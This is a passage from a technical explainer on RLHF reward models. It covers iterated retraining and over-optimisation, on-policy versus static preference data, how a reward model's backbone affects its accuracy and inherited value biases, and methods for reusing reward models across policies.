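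The crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the earlier data. Part of the improvement may have come from having more data or from better workers, since Bai and colleagues thought worker quality had probably risen during the project. They therefore ran another experiment with dataset size held constant, and it supported the same conclusion.

Meta did this on a much larger scale for Llama 2. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, growing from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Before each new round of tuning, labellers compared answers from the latest version of the chat model. Meta explained that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it isn't trained on the new policy's answers.

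Both companies kept the old comparisons at each step. A DeepMind team did the same with agents that follow instructions in a simulated 3D world. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the team trained its second reward model on the old and new feedback combined.

### Four rounds of retraining in AlpacaFarm

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what such repetition is worth. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total reward is

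$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Over $k$ rounds, repetition therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$ and the fourth only $0.29\,\beta d$, so each round adds less than the one before, even under these favourable assumptions.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF using AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and simulated labellers for cheap RLHF experiments. In each of four rounds, the latest policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, answered 1,000 instructions twice. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and then a new policy. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

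With a single round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. In the main comparison, where every round restarted the policy from the SFT model, the gold score stayed positive after four rounds for every method of combining the data. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The KL penalty was very weak, with $\beta$ at 0.0001, so these policies moved further from the SFT model than many developers would allow.

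Wolf and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which comparisons to train the proxy on: the newest 1,000, everything collected so far, or 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds. Training on everything was clearly best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round it used 4,000 comparisons against 1,000 for the alternatives, so this isn't a fair test of old labels against new ones.

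The equal-sized sample is more informative about reuse. By the fourth round, about three quarters of it came from earlier policies, yet it did slightly better than 1,000 comparisons that were all new, so the old comparisons had evidently kept most of their value. One likely reason is that each round restarted the policy from the SFT model, so during training it again produced the kinds of answer the older comparisons covered.

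Old reward models were less useful than old comparisons. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their parameters, gave about the same result as using the newest one alone. With the larger reward models, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to training on all the data, but this required running up to four reward models at once.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a reward model retrained on new labels, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still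 didn't recover.

These results all come from small models and simulated labels. The gold reward model is more consistent than people are, so similar gains might require more than 1,000 human comparisons per round.

### Is on-policy data always better?

The evidence so far favours fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers, but work on DPO suggests the choice is less simple. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for one or two rounds. Each round used either the model's own answers or a fixed set that other models had written for UltraFeedback. PairRM, an automatic judge, labelled both. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

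| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Static, then static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Static, then own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from the static set. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own answers, but far more once it had trained on the static set. Phi-2 got worse when it started by learning from its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse answers early on and high-quality ones later, when it can write them itself.

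Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) offer a related explanation in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* Their analysis and experiments indicate that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers, while the rejected ones often matter little. They also prove, for an idealised case, that DPO can't make a good answer more probable if that answer never appears in the comparisons. A weak policy produces few good answers, so it has few to learn from when it trains only on its own.

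These results only partly apply to reward models. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so an answer better than anything the policy can write is valuable. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes during training, including bad answers that look good. It can hardly learn to give the tornado answer a low score from comparisons in which every answer is sensible. Sun and colleagues also kept their judge fixed, so they did not test whether a reward model trained on old answers stays accurate on new ones.

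In an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Pythia and UltraFeedback, a reward model trained on half of each kind of answer was nearly as accurate on either kind as a model trained on that kind alone. For a team that already has old comparisons, adding some new ones looks more sensible than replacing the whole set.

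## What does a reward model inherit from the model it is built on?

A developer who switches to a new backbone can retrain on the old comparisons, but the new reward model may not make the same judgements as the old one. Several teams have tested this by changing only the backbone.

### Forty backbones, one set of comparisons

In December 2024, half of the 30 best reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard used a Llama 3 model as their backbone. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) examined how the choice of backbone affects performance. They built reward models from 40 chat models from ten publishers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each one for a single pass over HelpSteer2-Preference, with a learning rate tuned to that backbone, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 test comparisons.

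| Size of backbone | Llama 3 model | Best alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Llama-3.2-1B: 55.6% | Gemma-2-2B: 69.9% | 14.3 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Llama-3.2-3B: 56.9% | Qwen2.5-3B: 70.5% | 13.6 |
| 6 billion or more | Llama-3.1-8B: 68.7% | Qwen2.5-7B: 76.1% | 7.4 |

The gain of "up to 14%" that Ahrabian and colleagues report is therefore in percentage points. The better backbone in the first row also has twice as many parameters as the other, but the two backbones in the second row are almost the same size.

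Much of the gap may come from the small dataset. HelpSteer2-Preference has fewer than 10,000 comparisons, and the researchers saw a lot of overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. They also trained every backbone on a version of the data in which people had rated each answer for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. With these ratings, Llama-3.2-3B scored 77.7%, up from 56.9%, and Qwen2.5-3B's lead over it shrank to 3.1 points. A backbone that does badly with a few thousand comparisons may therefore do well with a different kind of label.

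### Predicting which backbone will do well

These experiments took about 4,500 hours of GPU time, so a way to choose a backbone with less computation would be useful. Ahrabian and colleagues compared their results with each backbone's scores on more than 30 standard benchmarks. Scores on several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or above with reward model accuracy. The most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples designed to mislead models. But the backbones varied widely in size, and a correlation can be high simply because large models do better than small ones at most tasks. No single benchmark predicted the best five backbones well.

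A regression did better using five inputs: two coding benchmarks, one on toxic language, one on following instructions, and the number of parameters. Its overlap with the true top five to ten was 18% higher on average than that of the most strongly correlated benchmark. However, the researchers fitted the final regression to the same 40 backbones they used to check it, so it may do worse on new ones.

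The choice of checkpoint within a lineage matters too. With ratings as labels, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9%. Reward models built on its Tülu 3 descendants scored 84.2% with the SFT checkpoint, 81.6% with the checkpoint after DPO, and 80.2% with the finished model. *RewardBench 2* also reports that skills from post-training carry over to the reward model. The decline after SFT was seen in only one lineage, but a team that still has its SFT checkpoint can easily try it as a backbone.

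### Equal accuracy, different choices

Two reward models can be equally accurate and still choose different answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained Google's T5 model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

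Each reward model then picked the best of 16 new summaries. Two reward models built on the same pretrained copy made the same pick 57% of the time, and two built on different copies did so 40% of the time. Random picks would match about 6% of the time. Retraining a reward model on the same pretrained copy therefore changes many of its picks, and using a copy from a new pretraining run changes more, even with the same architecture and source of text. Switching from Llama to Qwen also changes the architecture and the source of text.

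When the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, a larger T5 reward model scored the pick above the SFT model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when a single reward model picked. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all five make. When Eisenstein and colleagues used such an average to train a policy for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, though lists appeared in only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. A reward model built on a new backbone may therefore repeat an old error, and agreement between reward models with different backbones is weak evidence that they are right.

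### Scoring every one-word answer

Unlike differences between random seeds, differences between model families might have a consistent direction. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for reward models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first.

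One such pair could be a coincidence. Across all ten reward models, those with the same base model ranked tokens more alike, but the shared base explained little once the researchers accounted for how close the models were on the RewardBench leaderboard (p < 0.10). Three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five, so ten models are too few to separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard position.

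In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested for a specific difference using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for measuring values in language. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, relationships with others ("love", "family"). The researchers scored its nouns with the same ten reward models, using 27 wordings of the question about the greatest thing and 27 of the question about the worst, and compared the median ranks.

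Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to a question about the greatest thing, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This reversal suggests that the differences reflect values, since a word that is merely familiar to a model should rank higher for both questions. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43) and extended to the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy trains on the scores. On average, the top ten for Gemma-based reward models contained five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for Llama-based ones contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

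Results from a second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, were less consistent. When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score such words highly, whatever the question.

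### Log-probabilities as an implicit reward

If these differences come from the backbone, they should exist before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers. They found the same split between agency and communion, and the same reversal for negative questions, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

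They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. DPO's implicit reward compares a trained policy with its own reference, but the same formula works for any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the usual offset for each prompt. Training on the implicit reward would turn $\pi_1$ into $\pi_2$, provided that $\pi_1$ gives some probability to every answer that $\pi_2$ can produce. The reward describes which answers training would have had to favour to turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained Llama this way.

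The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw, as these invented probabilities show (with $\beta$ at 1):

| Answer | Probability under Gemma | Probability under Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 5% | 40% | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 60% | 10% | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| A fragment of code | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The fragment of code has the largest log-ratio, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

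$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_1 + \pi_2)\,(\log \pi_2 - \log \pi_1)$$

The weighted score shows where the two models' answers visibly differ, though it is no longer the exact reward that turns one model into the other. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition". Those ten words received the ten highest weighted scores.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among the roughly 85,500 tokens the two models share, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. All 21 results come from a single question, though.

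How the difference reaches the reward model is unknown. Developers discard the layer that produces token probabilities when they build a reward model, so the difference presumably persists in the hidden representations. Christian and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Would more data, or different data, remove the difference?

Training on enough comparisons might erase an inherited difference. Christian and colleagues tested this by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback collection.

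In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the first checkpoint and then narrowed. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 comparisons. The remaining gap hardly changed during the rest of the first pass or the second pass.

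The results across runs give more support to the idea that data can solve the problem. Reward models trained on more comparisons ended up closer together, and Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. But this doesn't hold for every backbone. Reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and the gap persisted after 106,000 comparisons. In the Skywork run it didn't narrow at all. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training method is designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

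Different data is harder to rule out. Switching between Skywork and Unified Feedback made little difference, but neither dataset was designed to address the distinction between agency and communion. Razin and colleagues' formula for how one comparison affects other scores may explain why general data works slowly. A comparison of two pieces of code will hardly change how "freedom" ranks against "love" if the backbone represents the code and the words as unrelated. A few thousand comparisons that address the distinction directly might have more effect than 100,000 that don't, but the experiments didn't include any targeted comparisons.

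The training method may also have limited the change. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the backbone's parameters frozen. Training all the parameters might erase more of what the reward model inherits. Each point in their comparison of dataset sizes is a single reward model, so some of the variation could be noise.

### Retraining on old comparisons

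Few teams have 100,000 human comparisons. A team that started from HelpSteer3-Preference would need about 60,000 more, which would cost about \$1.2 million at \$20 each. Retraining on the old comparisons still saves labels. The new reward model should rank responses as the old one did where those comparisons clearly show which response people prefer, but elsewhere its rankings will partly depend on the new backbone. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset is unlikely to reveal this, because those pairs lack the same evidence.

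Using one backbone for both the reward model and the policy could strengthen an inherited preference. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward model inherits a score gap of 0.5 in the same direction. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal policy would favour "freedom" by 5.4 to 1, even if no labeller had expressed a view. The KL penalty wouldn't correct this, because the reference model has the same preference. Christian and colleagues didn't train any policies, so the size of the effect in ordinary, longer answers is unknown.

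To check for changed judgements, a team can run both reward models on the 900 pairs of a label audit and pay people to label only the pairs they disagree on. If the models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the labels cost about \$3,600 instead of \$18,000. These labels show which reward model is more accurate and on what subjects the two differ, but not the errors that both make.

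## Can a reward model built on one model train another?

When a team replaces its policy, the cheapest option is to keep the old reward model's checkpoint and have it score the new policy's answers. In the most direct test of this, reported in *RewardBench 2*, reward models with excellent benchmark scores barely improved a policy from a closely related lineage. However, the training code may partly explain this result, and another project has used its reward models to improve policies from several families.

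### Four answers per prompt

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot, so reward models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Five of its six areas are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following exact instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". In these areas, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

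The sixth area covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Here a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" could train a policy to answer "red" every time.

Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The researchers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also trained 120 reward models. They list the best one for each of 18 combinations of backbone and data, and eight of these were trained for two passes over the comparisons. It is therefore worth testing whether a second pass helps, even though the usual limit is one.

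To see whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, the researchers had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question. The questions came from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and the answers came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, Ai2's supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

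That correlation depends on the policy. The researchers also tried generating the answers with stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the reward model's choice hardly mattered. They kept the weaker model because its answers made it possible to tell good reward models from bad ones. A team with a strong policy should therefore expect a lower correlation.

### Seventeen training runs

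The researchers then used 17 of their own reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Ai2's DPO version of the same model scores 60.3. The table groups the 17 runs by the reward model's backbone and training data. "Tülu data" means 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and "Skywork data" means 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets.

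| Backbone and data of the reward model | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu; Tülu data, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama Instruct; Tülu data, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu; Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tülu; poor models trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

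The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

A Tülu-based reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models, at 72.9, was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and raised the policy's score only to 54.5. A reward model that scored 21.9, worse than guessing in most areas, raised it to about the same level, 54.2.

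Among the nine Tülu-based reward models in the first row, benchmark scores made little difference to the policies trained with them. The policy with the highest score after PPO, 60.7, was trained with one of the least accurate reward models. All nine policies scored about the same as Ai2's DPO version. A benchmark can help a team reject a bad reward model, but in this setup it did not help to choose among decent ones.

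### The same comparisons on two backbones

The groups in the table differ in several ways at once, but some runs match closely. The reward models below all used the same learning rate and one pass over the data, and differ only in their backbone and the comparisons they were trained on. Where two runs had the same listed settings, the table gives both scores after PPO.

| Comparisons | Tülu 3 8B SFT as backbone | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as backbone |
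|---|---|---|
| Tülu data | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tülu and Skywork data | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |

Changing the backbone lowered the score by about 3.5 points with the Tülu data and 5 points with both datasets. Runs with the same listed settings differed by only 0.8 and 1.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drops.

Meta and Ai2 built the two backbones from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but trained it separately to follow instructions. If that difference lowers scores this much, a reward model from another model family might do worse, but none of the 17 runs included one. Using a backbone from a later stage of Ai2's own training did no harm. Reward models built on the final Tülu model, which had also been through DPO and reinforcement learning, trained the SFT policy to scores of 59.8 and 59.9.

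*RewardBench 2* calls its Tülu-based reward models "on-policy" and its Llama-based ones "off-policy", but these terms refer to the backbone, not the data. Each row of the table above holds the comparisons fixed, so these runs don't test whether it matters who wrote the answers. The Tülu data includes answers by Tülu 3 SFT, the policy being trained, and the Llama-based reward models were trained on them too. Collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's answers would therefore not have been enough to prevent the failure.

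The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right backbone but still lagged behind. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and the PPO prompts, which came from the Tülu data. But the Skywork data also differs from the Tülu data in its answers, labels and size, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Adding Tülu comparisons to the Skywork data brought the policy back up to 60.4, so a team with an unsuitable old dataset may only need to add to it.

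### Possible causes

The best-of-16 test used answers the same policy wrote before PPO training, and the Llama-based reward models chose better among them than any of the Tülu-based ones used in the PPO experiment. The Llama-based models could evidently judge those answers, so the problem must have arisen during PPO.

Over-optimisation is the obvious explanation, but with the worst Llama-based reward model it would have had to set in almost at once, which is odd. Each score in the table comes from the best checkpoint of a run, across several training settings, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would be scored at its peak. With that reward model, the peak was only 0.4 points above the start.

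The Llama-based reward models may also have had low reward variance, or a scale of scores that made the KL penalty relatively stronger. The researchers repeated the runs with these reward models after reducing the penalty's weight $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. A slightly too strong penalty is therefore a less likely explanation, but a threefold difference in scale would need a larger reduction in $\beta$.

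Reward models also slightly favour answers from their own model family. The researchers had them rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and reward models built on Llama Instruct ranked Llama answers higher than the other reward models did. Tülu-based and Qwen-based reward models also favoured their own families, whichever comparisons they had trained on. A Llama-based reward model could therefore push a Tülu policy towards Llama's way of writing, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. This seems unlikely to prevent nearly all improvement, though, since Llama Instruct is itself a capable model.

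The value function, the network that estimates how much reward to expect from an unfinished answer, is a more interesting possible cause. *RewardBench 2* doesn't report which model its value networks were started from, but Ai2 has usually started them from the reward model. It did so in the earlier project whose PPO settings *RewardBench 2* adopted, according to the public description of a value network from that project, *tulu v2.5 7b uf mean 7b uf rm value*. *TÜLU 3* (2024) also started the value network from a reward model, and compared this with starting from the DPO model.

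If *RewardBench 2* followed the same practice, changing the reward model also changed the value network. The Llama-based runs would then have used a value network whose backbone was trained on different instruction data, and any poor early estimates would make the policy's training signal noisy even if the final scores were right.

How long this would last is uncertain. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a value network started from an ordinary reward model takes 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. If the Llama-based value networks needed only somewhat longer, the delay could explain part of the gap, but probably not all. The paper also proposes reward models that already score unfinished answers consistently, so one frozen network can serve as both reward model and value network. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%.

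The researchers could settle the matter with a simple experiment, by giving every run the same initial value network, built on the policy, and changing only the reward model. They could also do without a value network, an option that NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes for its training software.

Frick and colleagues' human votes are a rough substitute, because their DPO runs had no value network. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from an unrelated family, did better in the votes than the one trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which was built on the policy model itself. Shared lineage gave no visible advantage in this comparison, though two reward models are too few to establish a rule.

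### Different tokenizers

All 17 reward models split text into the same tokens as the policy, because the researchers found other combinations complicated to implement. The difficulty is in the software, since a reward model needs only the finished text. A program can convert the policy's tokens back into text, split it again with the reward model's own tokenizer, and return a single score. PPO then assigns this score to the end of the answer and computes the KL penalty from the policy's own tokens.

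Software that skips this conversion needs the policy and the reward model to have matching vocabularies. Ai2's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the documentation for the code library used in these experiments, says that the program stops with an error if the two vocabularies differ in size. Equal sizes don't guarantee a match, because two tokenizers can each have 128,000 entries and assign the same number to different words. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes a looser arrangement, in which a separate program supplies the reward.

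Conversion doesn't help with the value network, which works token by token. A team with a reward model from another family would initialize the value network from the policy or use a training method that doesn't use one.

Models that share a tokenizer can still use different chat formats. Tülu and Llama Instruct, for example, mark the start of a user's or an assistant's turn differently. A reward model trained on one format may give odd scores to text in the other, so engineers should convert the format as well as the tokens.

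### Scoring by comparison with a reference answer

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a method meant to make reward models less dependent on any one policy or set of preferences. POLAR adds a pretraining stage in which the network learns to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model.

For each prompt $x$, one model writes two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model writes a third, $b$. The network takes the prompt and two answers as input, and training minimises

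$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, a_1, a_2) - r_\theta(x, a_1, b)\big)\big]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to pairs of answers instead of single answers. The pair from one model should score higher than the mixed pair, even if the model that wrote $b$ gives much better answers. Nobody has to label anything, since the researchers know which model wrote each answer. They drew the models from a large pool with different architectures and sizes.

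Dou and colleagues justify the method with the formula for the ideal policy, which expresses any reward as a log-ratio between a target policy and a starting policy. They infer that a network able to measure the difference between policies is a useful starting point for modelling any reward. The exact ratio is only loosely connected to the label "same author or different author", so the practical results are better evidence for the method than the derivation.

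Human judgement comes in at the next stage. One model writes three answers to a prompt and people rank them. The best becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best higher than the worst when it compares each with that reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1, y_2) - r_\theta(x, y_1, y_3)\big)\big]$$

During reinforcement learning, POLAR compares the policy's answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. For the question about the sky, the reference could be the explanation of Rayleigh scattering. An answer scores higher the more it resembles that explanation in the ways that mattered to the people who did the ranking.

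A reward model can train an unrelated policy, at least when it has reference answers to work from. Training with the POLAR reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.49% to 70.47%. It also improved InternLM3 models. Llama and Qwen were pretrained separately, so the reward model's backbone can be related to at most one of them.

Those references make it hard to tell how much the reward model itself contributed. A good reference gives POLAR the right answer, and a policy rewarded for coming closer to it is partly learning by imitation. References also give POLAR an advantage in comparisons of accuracy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred answer in 81.0% of pairs on science and technical subjects, compared with 54.8% for leading alternatives, but an ordinary reward model scores answers without a reference.

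Reward models that score answers against a reference need one for every training prompt, written by a person or a strong language model. If someone paid \$15 an hour takes ten minutes over each, 10,000 references cost \$25,000 in wages. A good reference remains useful when the policy changes, unlike a comparison between two answers by an old model, so a team that replaces its policy every few months could spread that cost over several models.

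### Adding the reward to a new model

Fine-tuning normally changes the parameters of one model, so it has to be repeated when a better pretrained model appears. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by storing the change in a separate network, which can then steer the new model without further training.

In a language model, the separate network reads the text so far, $x$, and gives a score $r_\theta(x,y)$ to every possible next token $y$. The combined model's probability for that token is

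$$\tilde{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\tilde{Z}_\theta(x)}\, \tilde{\pi}_{\text{pt}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_{\text{pt}}$ is the new pretrained model and $\tilde{Z}_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the ideal-policy formula again, but for a single token the sum in $\tilde{Z}$ has only as many terms as the vocabulary, so a program can compute it. Chijiwa and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, because the network can learn the scale for itself.

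Suppose the text so far is "The sky is blue because of" and only three tokens can follow. The table shows, with invented numbers, how the same rewards affect two pretrained models.

| Next token | Reward | Old model | Old model with reward | New model | New model with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | 1.0 | 10% | 27% | 40% | 69% |
| light | 0 | 45% | 45% | 30% | 19% |
| the | −0.5 | 45% | 27% | 30% | 12% |

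The rewards favour the precise answer in both cases, and the new model's better knowledge of physics adds to the effect.

The researchers combine the reward network with the old pretrained model and train only the reward network, so that the combination gives the correct token a higher probability. The training data are ordinary labelled examples, as in SFT, rather than human choices between answers. The method therefore transfers what a model learned from examples. Whether it would work as well with rewards learned from comparisons is a separate question.

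An earlier method, emulated fine-tuning, computes its reward as the log-ratio between the old fine-tuned model's probabilities and the old pretrained model's. It has to run three models for every token, while Portable Reward Tuning runs two. Chijiwa and colleagues report that Portable Reward Tuning matches emulated fine-tuning's accuracy closely on vision and language tasks, with less computation and memory. It still needs extra computation whenever the model is used, because it runs a second network for every token, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

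They also prove that the combined models stay close if the pretrained models are close. If the KL divergence between the old and new pretrained models is at most $\varepsilon$, and no token's exponentiated reward is more than a constant multiple of the average, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}_\theta\big) \le O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value therefore halves the bound. The result applies to one token at a time, and differences can accumulate over a long answer. It also guarantees similarity rather than quality, so it is of limited use to a team that adopted the new model because it behaves differently.

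The strictest condition is a shared vocabulary. The reward network has one output for every token, and the formula adds the 500th output to the new model's score for its 500th token, so both must refer to the same token. A reward network built for Llama 2 can't steer Llama 3, because Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000. An ordinary reward model scores finished text, so one built for Llama 2 could at least be tried on Llama 3.

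### Teaching a stronger reward model

A team could also use the old reward model to label pairs of answers, then train a new reward model with a stronger backbone on those labels. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the new model turns out better than the old one.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model's labels can train a larger one, using Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion. The small model trained on the original labels for half of a dataset. It then labelled each pair of responses in the other half with the probability that one was better, rather than a firm choice. The large model trained on that second half with only these probabilities as labels. The study used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness, and tested each large model on the dataset it was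 trained on and on the other two of the same kind.

With this plain method, the student outperformed its teacher on the teacher's own dataset in 9 of 12 cases and on unfamiliar datasets in 22 of 24, though often by a small margin. The large models did better when trained directly on the original labels. On average, the students scored 1.0 point lower than these models on familiar data and 6.4 points lower on unfamiliar data.

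The weak teacher's labels account for only 1.2 points of that larger gap. Students would still have been about 5.2 points behind if they had been trained on their own dataset's original labels. That remainder comes from the difference between datasets, which vary in their prompts, answers and labelling instructions. For a team moving to a stronger backbone, a change in the kind of question users ask may matter more than using an old reward model as a teacher.

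Le and colleagues suspected that students lose general knowledge as they adapt to one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving the hidden representations $h$ of the answers away from those of the original pretrained model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda\, \big\| h_{\theta} - h_{\text{ref}} \big\|^2$$

The norm here stands for an average over the answer's tokens and the entries of each representation. The next table gives the change in accuracy from teacher to student, in percentage points, for students trained on HelpSteer3-Preference.

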